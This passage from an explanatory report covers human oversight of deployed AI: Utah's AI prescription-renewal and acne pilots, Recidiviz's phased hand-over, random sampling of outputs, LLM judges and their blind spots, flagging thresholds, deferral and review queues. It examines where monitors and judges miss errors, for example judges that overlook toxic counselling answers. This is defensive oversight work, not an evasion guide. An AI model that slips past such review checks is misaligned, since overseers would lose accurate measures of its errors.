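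The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every refill, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two. This is a good answer for phase one, when a patient gets a physician's approval much as before. It is weaker on the Board's main concern, renewal without a physician's judgement, which begins in phase two. The officials did not define consistent safety.

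The state did make changes. In its May memo, the Office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the list. The AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding before each refill of certain blood thinners and escalate if the patient reported any. Patients on those drugs would also have to see a physician at around day 90. Doctronic would encourage patients to share their health records or take a free telehealth appointment, and would record the reason if they declined both. The Office decided against requiring this because doing so would exclude some of the roughly 22% of Utah adults who, by one estimate, have no regular doctor. It also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that denied liability for malpractice.

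Mello had criticised the lack of a plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since started an evaluation, and its slides for the Board also list outside validation of Doctronic's reported data. An outside evaluation could fix several of the weaknesses above, particularly if its physicians review a random set of approved renewals and can see patients' full records. The American College of Physicians wants independently validated evidence of safety before any move to autonomous renewals.

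The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that physicians were still reviewing every refill order and that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. By then the pilot was about nine months into a 12-month agreement, which allows one extension of up to a year. The pilot had moved more slowly than its critics feared, but with a few months left on its waiver, Doctronic had a strong reason to press for the next phase.

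### Nolla's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a year-long pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes by itself, with a physician reviewing its decisions daily at first and later reviewing a weekly sample.

Accounts differ on the length of the middle stage. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes it as "covering 500 patients", which suggests 600 patients in the first two stages combined. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) says it ends at the 500th patient, which would make it 400 patients long. The difference has little effect on the evidence, because with no serious harm and one prescription per patient, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be 0.5% after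 600 patients and 0.6% after 500.

Nolla's first stage is less than half as long as Doctronic's, even though choosing a first treatment is usually harder than continuing an old one. The shorter stage is reasonable because the stakes are lower. The AI works from facial photographs and structured medical data, can pick only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and does not treat severe acne. A badly chosen cream is less likely to cause serious harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner, and daily review lets a physician correct most mistakes early in the treatment. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but this is again the company's own figure.

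The state also wrote some lessons from Doctronic into the contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and provides for state-vetted outside auditors to validate Nolla's data.

### Recidiviz's gradual hand-over

Recidiviz, a US nonprofit that makes software for prisons, probation and parole, also reduces human review in stages, but it has explicit rules for moving between them. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes the process for a tool that transcribes and summarises meetings between officers and the people they supervise. A wrong summary could affect someone's liberty, for instance if it reports drug use that the person had denied.

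| Phase | Officers testing the tool | Human review | Weekly limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | All outputs, within two business days | 20 meetings |
| 2 | Up to 5 | All outputs, with an LLM judge in parallel | 50 meetings |
| 3 | Up to 10 | 10%, including everything flagged | 200 meetings |
| 4 | Up to 20 | A statistically meaningful sample, with the LLM judge on all outputs | None |

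The weekly limits restrict how many people a fault can affect while evidence is scarce. They also keep the reviewers' work manageable. At the limit, reviewers read 20 summaries a week in phase 1, 50 in phase 2 and 20 again in phase 3.

Phase 2 is the most useful part of the design because people and the LLM judge grade the same outputs, so Recidiviz can count the bad summaries the judge missed and calculate its recall directly. This becomes much harder once people stop reading everything. A weakness of phase 3 is that flagged outputs count toward the 10% that people review. If the judge flags 15 of 200 summaries, reviewers can pick only five of the other 185, and they can find what the judge missed only among those five.

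Reviewers grade each output as good, partial or bad. A bad output could lead officials to take the wrong action, such as treating someone as having broken the terms of their supervision. A partial output has significant inaccuracies that cause inconvenience or reduce trust, such as giving a task to the wrong person. The tool advances to the next phase only when the rates of both are below set limits, which get stricter at each phase. A sustained rise in errors sends the tool back a phase. Inagaki does not give the limits, so outsiders cannot judge whether they are strict enough, but Recidiviz has at least committed to a standard before seeing the results.

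### When to move forward or back

Utah's Doctronic agreement has no such standard. It lists benchmarks, including the approval rate and the rate of agreement with physicians, but no pass marks, so an agreement rate of 91% could count as a success or a failure. The published descriptions of Nolla's stages also give patient numbers instead of required results. This will matter beyond these two companies, since the state has asked the Medical Licensing Board to help assess about 40 new pilot proposals.

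A better rule would set a maximum rate of serious errors in advance and require the upper bound of the estimate, not just the observed rate, to fall below it. With a maximum of 1%, reviewers would need about 300 cases if they found no serious errors, about 470 if they found one and about 630 if they found two. At one renewal per patient, the 250 patients in Doctronic's phase one would provide too few cases even if reviewers found no serious errors. The rule should also count serious errors separately from ordinary disagreements, such as a physician's wish for one more blood test.

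The Doctronic agreement also has no procedure for returning to an earlier phase. The state can end the agreement at any time, and officials say they can modify the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. But ending a pilot is a drastic response to a moderate rise in errors, so officials may put it off. A planned return to full review would be easier to use.

Deciding when to return to full review is hard because small samples vary by chance. If the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians review 5% of them, they read 50. With a serious error rate of 1%, they would find at least one error in about 39% of months, and if the rate doubled, in about 64%. One month's results are weak evidence either way. Waiting for a sustained rise, as Recidiviz does, avoids overreacting to chance, but errors continue in the meantime. It makes sense to combine that rule with an immediate return to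 full review after any error that causes, or could easily have caused, severe harm.

Updates to the AI need their own review rule. If Doctronic tunes its AI to approve more renewals, the results from the first 250 patients no longer describe the version in use. The company's proposal provides for regular updates, but the agreement does not require physicians to resume prior approval after one. They should resume it after an update that loosens the criteria for escalation, because the AI would then approve renewals that the earlier version would have sent to a physician. They hardly need to when an update only removes a drug from the list.

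## Random sampling of live outputs

Once reviewers stop checking every output, what they can learn depends on how they choose the ones they read. In the running example, an assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, of which 200 are seriously wrong. Reviewers would find errors in 14% of the answers they read if they read only flagged ones, and in 0.04% if they read only unflagged ones. Neither figure is close to the true rate of 0.2%. Complaints are a poor guide too, because users complain only about errors they notice.

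If answers are selected at random, with each equally likely to be chosen whether or not it was flagged, the sample's error rate is an unbiased estimate of the error rate across all answers, meaning that it would be right on average over many samples. Selecting answers by complaint, detector score or a manager's hunch doesn't guarantee this.

### Drawing and grading the sample

The organisation first has to define the population, the set of outputs that the error rate will describe. The definition has to be clear, such as "all answers delivered in March" rather than "typical conversations". The sampling unit also matters, because a random sample of answers gives heavy users more weight than a random sample of users would. If the organisation has promised some business customers not to read their data, the error rate describes only outputs for the remaining customers.

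Software then draws the sample. For *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of AI benchmarks, software screened a huge collection of research papers, and the researchers checked random samples of its decisions. They sorted the records and fixed the random seed, the number that starts the random generator, so that anyone with the same list could repeat the draw. Outputs can also be chosen by rule rather than at random. Google Cloud's *Sampling rules* describes how contact centres can set criteria for which conversations staff review by hand. A rule that picked long calls might be useful for training, but the error rate would apply only to long calls.

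Reviewers should grade outputs without seeing the verdict of a detector or an LLM judge, because a reviewer who sees a "pass" may read less carefully. *Governance by Evidence* (2025), which used AI to find legally regulated data in published prediction models, hid the AI's labels and reasons from its human reviewer. For chatbot answers, the simplest way to hide verdicts is to shuffle flagged and unflagged answers together. Hiding verdicts does not help with errors that reviewers fail to recognise. If they catch only 80% of serious errors, a true error rate of 0.2% will be measured as 0.16%.

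The last steps are to calculate the rate and act on it. After a human audit, *Governance by Evidence* multiplied one of its main AI-generated counts by 0.415, so every 1,000 items in the AI's count became 415 in the published one. For a live product, acting also means correcting individual errors where possible, tracing their causes, and comparing the rate with a limit set beforehand.

### How many answers to read

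Suppose a system gives 100,000 answers a day, 200 of them seriously wrong, and reviewers read 500 at random. They will find about one serious error a day on average, and none on 37% of days. After 30 days they will have read 15,000 answers and found about 30 errors. From this they can estimate an error rate of 0.2%, plus or minus 0.07 percentage points, or between about 130 and 270 wrong answers a day. Halving that margin would take four times as much reading, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

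Measuring what the detector misses is harder. It misses 40 errors a day among 98,842 unflagged answers, so reviewers who read 15,000 unflagged answers over a month will find about six. With six errors, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 18 to 86 misses a day. If reviewers also read every flagged answer, and so know that the detector catches 160 errors a day, they can place its recall between 65% and 90%, which is too wide a range to distinguish a good detector from a mediocre one.

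A sample with no errors can still leave many undetected. For the survey *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, a reviewer read 200 of the 980,323 records that the software had left out at one stage, and judged none of them eligible. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* rightly describes this result as "not proof of negligible omissions". By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the excluded records, or about 14,700, could still have been eligible. That bound is approximate because the sample took 40 records from each year instead of drawing from all the years together.

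The precision of an estimated error rate depends far more on the number of outputs people read than on the percentage they read. Rules for human review often set a percentage, such as the 5–10% of renewals that physicians will check each month in the last phase of Utah's Doctronic pilot. The table shows a 10% sample for three systems that are each wrong 2% of the time.

| Outputs in a month | Outputs read (10%) | Errors found | 95% Wilson interval |
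| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 50 | 1 | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 1.5% to 2.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1.9% to 2.1% |

A 10% sample is too small to distinguish an excellent product from a terrible one for the smallest system, and probably wasteful for the largest. Reading 100,000 answers at two minutes each would take about 20 people working full-time, and reading only 2,000 of the million would give almost the same interval as in the middle row.

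The percentage of outputs read has a small effect on the margin of error, called the finite population correction. It multiplies the margin by √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of outputs read and N is the total. Reading 2,000 of 20,000 outputs narrows the margin by about 5%, and 2,000 of a million narrows it by 0.1%. *Governance by Evidence* audited 1,000 of 19,405 papers, which narrows the margin by less than 3%.

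It is therefore better to choose the margin of error first. The number of outputs to read is roughly 1.96² × p(1 − p) divided by the square of the margin, where p is the expected error rate. Estimating a rate of about 2% to within half a percentage point takes around 3,000 outputs, whether the system produces 100,000 a month or 100 million. A system that produces fewer than 3,000 a month needs a longer sampling period or a wider margin.

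### Reading more from risky groups

Stratified sampling lets reviewers learn more from the same amount of reading. It divides the outputs into groups, or strata, and takes a random sample from each, so reviewers can read a larger share of the groups where they expect more errors. This would distort the estimate of the overall error rate, but reviewers can correct it with weights. If they read one answer in ten from a group, each answer they read counts as ten.

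In the example, suppose 5,000 of the daily unflagged answers score just below the detector's threshold and include 30 of the 40 misses. Over the month, reviewers read 15,000 unflagged answers as follows.

| | Scores just below the threshold | Lower scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unflagged answers per day | 5,000 | 93,842 |
| True misses per day | 30 | 10 |
| Answers read in the month | 4,275 | 10,725 |
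| Errors found | 26 | 1 |
| Estimated misses per day | 30 | 9 |

The reviewers find 27 errors instead of six. The weighted estimate is 39 misses a day, close to the true 40. If they forgot the weights and applied the rate of 27 in 15,000 to all the unflagged answers, they would get 178, more than four times the true number.

Under Neyman allocation, the number of answers to read from each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes, √(p(1 − p)). The product is 5,000 × 0.077, or about 386, for the risky group and 93,842 × 0.0103, or about 969, for the other, so 28% of the answers read come from the risky group. The margin of error falls from about 32 misses a day to 22. A simple random sample would need about 32,000 answers to achieve the same margin.

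The method has two weaknesses. Neyman allocation requires the error rates that reviewers are trying to measure, so in practice they use last month's results or a small pilot. The estimate for the lower scores is also based on a single error. If reviewers had found none, the estimated total would be 30 misses a day, and if they had found two, it would be 48. They still need to read the low-scoring answers, because errors that the detector does not recognise at all will be among them.

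Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested several ways of dividing the reading. They simulated audits of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had answered 80.54% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, and grouped its answers by the confidence it stated. With 200 human labels, the typical error of the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points when each group's share of the reading matched its share of the answers, and 2.41 points with Neyman allocation. Reading the same number of answers from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample, because too much of the reading went to tiny groups.

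Neyman allocation hardly helped in that test, but it halves the amount of reading in the example. It helps most when a small group contains most of the errors, which is common when serious errors are rare. The test also showed that the grouping does not have to be accurate. Most of the models Choi and colleagues examined were overconfident, but their confidence still separated better answers from worse ones, and random sampling within each group kept the estimate unbiased.

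### Detecting a change

An organisation also needs to know when the error rate rises. The standard tool is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s. It plots each sample's result against limits that results would rarely cross by chance alone, usually three standard deviations from the average.

In the example, a daily sample of 500 contains one error on average, with a standard deviation of about one, so the upper limit is four. Five or more errors in a day trigger an investigation. With a steady error rate, this would happen by chance about once every nine months.

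This chart detects large increases in the error rate quickly but can take weeks to detect small ones. If an update raised the rate tenfold, to 2%, the chart would signal it on the first day 97% of the time. If the rate doubled, to 0.4%, only 5% of days would cross the limit, and the average wait for a signal would be 19 days. By then the assistant would have given about 3,800 extra wrong answers. Grouping the results by week would cut the average wait only to about 16 days.

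A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, usually detects small, lasting changes sooner. Each day, the reviewers subtract a reference value, here 1.5, from the number of errors and add the result to a running total, which they never let fall below zero. Suppose they find 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 3 errors in a week. No day crosses the daily limit, but the week's total is 14 when they expected 7, and a total at least that high would happen by chance in about 1% of weeks. The running total reaches 3.5 by the end of the week. The organisation investigates when the running total passes a limit set in advance. A higher limit reduces false alarms but slows detection.

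### Using an LLM judge on every output

A language model can grade all 3 million of the month's answers, which people could not. The judge makes mistakes, but if reviewers grade a random subset of the same answers, they can measure those mistakes and correct for them. Prediction-powered inference is one way to do this. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

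estimated error rate = judge's rate on all outputs + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the random subset

Each verdict is 1 for a bad output and 0 for a sound one. Suppose the judge marks 0.50% of all answers as seriously wrong. On a random subset of 15,000, it marks 0.52% and the reviewers mark 0.20%. The reviewers' average verdict is 0.32 points lower than the judge's, so the estimate for all answers is 0.50% − 0.32% = 0.18%. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, because the reviews of the random subset are used to correct for the judge's average error.

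The corrected estimate is not necessarily more precise than the human sample alone. In the subset, the judge marked 78 answers as errors and the reviewers marked 30. If 24 of those were the same answers, the judge missed 6 real errors and raised 54 false alarms. The margin on the corrected estimate would then be about 0.10 percentage points, against 0.07 for the reviewers' grades alone. With a very large number of judged outputs, the basic correction improves precision only if the judge makes fewer mistakes in total than there are real errors. Here the judge would have made 60 mistakes against 30 real errors, despite agreeing with the reviewers on 99.6% of answers.

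A refinement called PPI++ solves this problem by giving the judge a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how useful the judge is. In the example, the best weight is about 0.31. The estimate becomes 0.19% and the margin falls to 0.06 points. Reviewers alone would need about 20,000 answers to get the same margin, so using the judge saves a modest amount of reviewing.

Research on how well this works in practice is mixed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), one of the more favourable papers, reports that statistical tests with prediction-powered corrections controlled the rate of false findings in about 3.7 million simulated trials, even when the judge had several biases at once. The software it describes requires at least 15 human labels. That may be enough for a quality score that varies from answer to answer, but 15 random answers from the assistant in the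 example would include no serious errors 97% of the time.

Choi and colleagues got less encouraging results when they had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairings on each of two benchmarks. They used a different correction, based on how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. On the text benchmark, only 6 of the 56 pairings needed fewer human labels than grading a random sample directly, and none did on the benchmark with images. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, it was right 84% of the time, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as skipping the judge. PPI++ would limit such losses because it can give a weak judge almost no weight.

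Whichever method an organisation uses, people need to label outputs from the current system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when human labels on one model's answers are used to correct LLM judges' scores for another model. On a set of biology questions, the judges were much better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers for one model than for the other. Reusing the correction produced a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the less accurate one. A company that replaces its chatbot's underlying model should therefore have people label a sample of the new model's answers.

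The examples in a judge's instructions also affect its results. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), giving a judge mostly examples of acceptable answers raised the accuracy it reported by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. Balancing the examples removed the inflation but did not make the judge reliable on individual answers. A judge's measured precision also depends on which cases are tested. In one part of *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), precision was 67% on hard cases and 96% in a representative sample, though the second figure came from only 24 cases. Human labels from hard cases can help improve a judge, but the correction needs labels from a random sample.

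The problem is more serious when the judge cannot detect a type of error at all. For *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental health professionals to rate answers that three language models and human therapists gave to real counselling questions. Five professionals rated each answer, and several language models then graded the same answers using the same criteria. The LLM judges generally gave higher scores than the experts. All of them gave every group of answers the lowest toxicity score, even where experts had marked content as harmful or inappropriate, and most identified none of the toxic or incorrect sentences that at least two experts had flagged. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

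If a judge never marks a certain kind of harm, its verdicts can't help estimate how common that harm is. The correction still works on average, but the estimate depends entirely on the random answers that people read, so the judge doesn't reduce the amount of human reading for that harm. If a judge is reliable on some kinds of question and weak on others, reviewers can concentrate on the weak areas. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) found that this saves the most human reviews when the judge's reliability varies widely.

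### Audits at Pinterest and Recidiviz

*PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, continuously audits an AI system that decides which posts people should review. Simpler models handle the easy posts, and a model that reads images and text scores the uncertain ones for low quality. Posts that score below a threshold pass automatically, and the others go to human reviewers. The audit covers these decisions about posts, so its results don't apply directly to chatbot answers, but the sampling problem is the same. Reviewers see nearly every post the model escalates and very few of those it passes.

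Pinterest therefore has people label a sample of the passed posts, records each post's probability of selection, and weights each label by one divided by that probability. Suppose reviewers find 900 bad posts among those escalated and two more in a 2% audit of those passed. Each of the two represents 50, so the estimated number of misses is 100 and the miss rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Without the weights, the rate would appear to be 2 out of 902, or 0.2%. Pinterest also limits extreme weights so that one bad post with a low probability of selection cannot dominate the result. This makes the estimate steadier but can bias it, usually by undercounting misses.

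The new system ran alongside the old model for three weeks without affecting decisions, then went into use. It passed 42% of uncertain posts automatically, compared with 20% before, and its estimated miss rate of 13.18% was slightly lower than the old model's. The system also sorts misses found in the audit by likely cause, such as a badly calibrated score, a misread image or an ambiguous policy. Gao and colleagues do not give the audit rate or the number of posts audited, so outsiders cannot tell whether chance could explain the lower miss rate.

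Random samples are valuable for improving a system as well as for measuring it. In an offline experiment, the team also retrained models on different selections of past posts, then measured the miss rate when each model passed the half of posts with the lowest scores. The miss rate was 15.56% after training on a random selection and 71.92% after training on posts that the model had previously got wrong.

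Recidiviz reports that people review 10% of meeting summaries in the third phase of its launches. After full release, according to Inagaki, people still check every summary that the LLM judge marks as bad or partial, and a sample of those it marks as good, because the underlying AI models can change unpredictably. Recidiviz does not give the size of that sample.

### The privacy of sampled conversations

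Reviewers have a specific reason to read a flagged conversation, but random sampling also exposes people whose conversations gave no cause for concern. In the running example, reviewers read 0.5% of answers, so someone who asks five questions a week has about a 73% chance of having at least one answer read within a year. If a larger service gave 100 million answers a day and reviewers still read 500 of them, that chance would be about 0.1%, and the estimate of the error rate would be just as precise. This is another reason to set the sample size as a number of answers instead of a percentage.

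Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared what ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek told consumers in February 2026. All five companies reserved the right to have people read conversations, but they rarely explained when a particular chat would be selected, and users usually had no way to find out. Google was the most direct, telling Gemini users not to enter confidential information or "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". It also kept reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted their activity.

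Companies reduce the risk by separating conversations from accounts. Google tells users in its *Chat AI Privacy Hub* that human reviewers may read and annotate their conversations after Google disconnects them from the users' accounts. But Christakis points out that names and unusual details in the text can still identify someone.

Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health. Companies would exempt these conversations from random quality sampling, and people would read them only in exceptional cases. This would protect users when they are most vulnerable, but it would also remove the best measure of error from the conversations where a wrong answer could do the most harm. Asking users to volunteer their conversations would recover some of the lost data, though volunteers may ask different questions from other users.

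Aggregate analysis can partly replace reading sampled conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic tool that uses language models to summarise individual conversations, group similar ones and describe the groups, so that staff can study patterns across millions of conversations without reading them. The tool drops groups below a minimum size, and Anthropic tells users that it gives employees no access to raw conversations. An organisation could use this kind of analysis to find growing topics and test them more heavily.

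The tool cannot replace human grading, however. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups use it, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. The company found that badly worded questions could lead to misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers tested their questions on a public set of chats, where they could check the results, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude conversations. Anthropic also excluded business customers from the pilot, so the results do not cover all use of Claude.

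The privacy protection is also imperfect. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of the tool on invented medical chats and found that private details could still leak through its layers of protection. An audit by Imperial College London for the pilot did not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not rule out the kind of attack they tested.

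## Choosing which outputs to flag for a reviewer

Random samples show how often a system is wrong, but they catch very few individual errors. To catch more, an organisation has to identify which outputs are likely to be bad and send those to reviewers. It needs signals that separate bad outputs from good ones and a rule for turning those signals into flags. It also has to decide whether users receive flagged outputs before review.

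### The signals

A detector's score is one signal for flagging an output. Fixed rules, such as Doctronic's rule for prescriptions with conflicting doses, are simpler and easy to explain and test, but they catch only problems that somebody foresaw. User reports can reveal unforeseen problems, but usually after the harm has occurred.

The AI model's own uncertainty is another signal. Software can read the probabilities the model gave to the words it chose, ask the model how confident it is, or have it answer the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested these methods on three small open models, using questions about company accounts. On the main test set, 15% to 23% of the answers that a model repeated in all eight attempts were wrong.

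Wang also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity as it generates an answer. With one of the models, reviewing the 20% of answers that the probe rated most suspicious would catch 45% of the errors. Choosing the 20% by asking the model whether its answer was right would catch 37%, and choosing them at random would catch 20%. But a probe requires access to the model's internals, and this one was less accurate on a second set of financial questions.

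In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between a model's repeated answers was a useful sign of correctness on mathematics problems but nearly useless on medical exam questions. When all 20 attempts at a medical question agreed, one small model was right 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. An organisation should therefore test a flagging signal on its own outputs before relying on it.

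A flag is more useful if it comes with a reason. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, let a model that moderates online content answer "inconclusive" when it lacked evidence or when the policy did not cover the case. They suggest sending the first kind of case to senior reviewers and using the second to improve the policy. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its own system does not distinguish cases where the software is uncertain from cases that it confidently judges to need a specialist.

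### From scores to flags

In the running example, the detector flags 1,158 of 100,000 daily answers and catches 160 of the 200 serious errors. Another 5,000 answers score just below the threshold, including 30 of the 40 serious errors the detector misses. The table adds a lower threshold that would also flag those 5,000 answers, and a higher threshold, for which the results are invented.

| Threshold | Flags a day | Errors flagged | Errors missed | False alarms | Precision |
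| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 400 | 120 | 80 | 280 | 30% |
| Original | 1,158 | 160 | 40 | 998 | 14% |
| Low | 6,158 | 190 | 10 | 5,968 | 3% |

Lowering the threshold catches more errors, but each extra error takes more work to find. Lowering it from the high setting to the original adds 758 flags and catches 40 more errors, or one for every 19 extra flags. Lowering it again, from the original to the low setting, catches one more error for every 167 extra flags.

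Most flags are false at all three thresholds because sound answers far outnumber wrong ones. The detector would have to flag only 0.16% of sound answers, instead of 1%, for half of its flags to be real errors at the original recall.

*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which describes a cheap AI screen in front of a more expensive AI reviewer, uses the same quantities to work out how much the screen passes on:

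share flagged = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate

In the example, this is 0.002 × 0.8 + 0.998 × 0.01 = 1.158%. False alarms make up 86% of that total, so reducing them is the main way to reduce the reviewers' workload.

The organisation also has to decide whether to hold back or release a flagged output before it is reviewed. If it holds back every flagged answer, 998 people a day will wait for an answer that was fine. If it releases them first, a reviewer can help only when there is still time to correct the error. Many systems use two thresholds to limit both problems. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes how social media platforms automatically remove posts that score above the higher threshold, keep those below the lower one and send the rest to human reviewers. A chatbot could similarly block the worst answers automatically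 and send only the borderline ones to reviewers.

### When a review is worth its cost

The right threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. Suppose an output has probability p of being bad, a bad output does harm costing H, a reviewer has a chance d of catching the error in time, and a review costs c. Without a review, the expected cost is pH. With a review, the organisation pays c and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − d)H. The review is worthwhile when it lowers the total:

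c + p(1 − d)H < pH, which simplifies to p × H × d > c

If a review costs $2, a serious error costs $500 and reviewers catch 80% of errors, a review is worth its cost when the probability of a serious error, p, is above 2 ÷ (500 × 0.8), or 0.5%. A review can therefore be worthwhile even when 99 out of 100 similar answers are sound, so a large share of false alarms does not by itself mean that the threshold is too low.

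Among the 5,000 answers just below the original threshold, 0.6% are wrong. Reviewing them would cost $10,000 a day and prevent 24 errors costing $12,000, so they narrowly qualify for review. The 93,842 answers with lower scores contain only 10 errors, and reviewing them would cost about $188,000 to prevent $4,000 of harm. The organisation should apply the rule to each band of scores, because the flagged answers can meet it on average even when one band is not worth reviewing.

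The threshold for review depends heavily on how much harm an error would cause. If an error cost $50,000, the threshold would fall to 0.005%, and even the lowest-scoring answers would qualify for review. This is the economic case for checking every output at the start of a medical pilot.

The rule has some practical complications:

- **Late reviews.** If the user has already received the answer and a correction would prevent only half the harm, the threshold doubles to 1%.
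- **Wrong rejections.** If reviewers block 2% of sound answers, at a cost of $20 each, every review effectively costs another $0.40, which raises the threshold to 0.6%.
- **Misleading scores.** A detector score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of error. Reviewers can find the real rate by grading a random sample from each band of scores.

Bachar and colleagues applied a cost rule to moderation decisions made by language models. They trained a small model to combine several signals and predict which decisions were wrong. When GPT-4o mini made about 900 decisions on English text, this approach escalated 148, compared with 331 under the lowest-cost single-signal method. On videos in 12 languages, it helped with some models and made no difference with others.

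They also report that the expected cost fell from $132 to $38, but that overstates the benefit because their formula deducts the cost of each avoided error from a total that already leaves it out. If we count only the reviews and the missed errors, the cost is roughly $120 with the trained model, over $200 with the single signal and $127 with no review. A review in this experiment cost 64% as much as an error, so reviewing could save little money however good the flags were.

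### Learning to defer

Another approach is to train a model to decide which cases to hand to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) named this "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly*. Earlier methods let a model hand over cases when it was uncertain. Learning to defer also takes into account how well the person is likely to do on each case.

Suppose an AI reads 60% of blurred scans correctly and a radiologist reads 55%, while on clear scans the AI gets 90% and the radiologist 99%. A rule based on the AI's uncertainty would send the radiologist the blurred scans, where human review lowers accuracy. It would be better to send the clear ones. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed a way to train one component to make predictions and another to decide when to defer, using examples of the expert's past decisions.

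Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that most methods treat a reviewer as equally accurate all day. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 was typical. Their system tracks how many cases a person has already handled and sends fewer as accuracy falls. It outperformed earlier methods on image classification tests, but the reviewers were simulated with assumed fatigue curves, and real reviewers may tire differently.

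Saketos and colleagues studied a system that learns while in use but gets feedback only on the answers it sends to an expert. If it classifies a type of answer as reliable too early, it stops sending those answers, and the mistake is never corrected. Their algorithm avoids this by making pessimistic assumptions about answers it has little evidence on, so it sends more of them to the expert at first.

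In simulations with the medical exam questions, a method that took the agreement between repeated answers at face value had 20 to 65 times the extra cost of the paper's best algorithm, measured relative to the best possible policy. The simulations assumed that experts are always right. Random sampling of unflagged outputs is a simpler protection against the same problem, because it keeps producing evidence about answers that the system treats as reliable.

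### Queues and priorities

At three minutes per review, reviewing 1,158 flags a day takes 58 hours, or about ten people reading for six hours each. The low threshold would take 308 hours a day. It passes the cost rule, but an organisation with ten reviewers would have to hire about 40 more to use it.

Reviewers also need some spare time, because flags arrive unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer, random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) review times, where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time spent reviewing. At 90%, the average wait is 9 review times, or 27 minutes if a review takes 3 minutes. At 98%, with only 9% more flags, it is 49 review times, or almost two and a half hours. If flags arrive as fast as the reviewer can handle them, or faster, the queue keeps growing.

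Sharing a queue shortens waits considerably. With ten reviewers taking items from one queue, the average wait in the same model is about 2 minutes when reviewers are busy 90% of the time and 14 minutes when they are busy 98% of the time. The wait still rises steeply near full capacity, so a manager who tries to keep everyone busy all the time will create long delays.

Lykouris and Weng explain that a fixed threshold overloads the queue at some times and wastes reviewers' time at others, because the numbers of posts and available reviewers both fluctuate. Saketos and colleagues extend the cost rule by adding the delay that each new item imposes on later ones. If one more flag causes $4 of delay at a busy time, a review effectively costs $6, and the threshold in the example rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. The threshold falls again as the queue clears.

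Another option is to review urgent items first. The table shows how long items wait on average for the single reviewer, in multiples of the time one review takes, if a tenth of the flags are urgent.

| Reviewer's load | All flags in order of arrival | Urgent flags, if reviewed first | Other flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 9 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| 98% | 49 | 1.1 | 54 |

Giving priority to a small urgent group barely delays everyone else. This stops working if staff mark half the queue as urgent.

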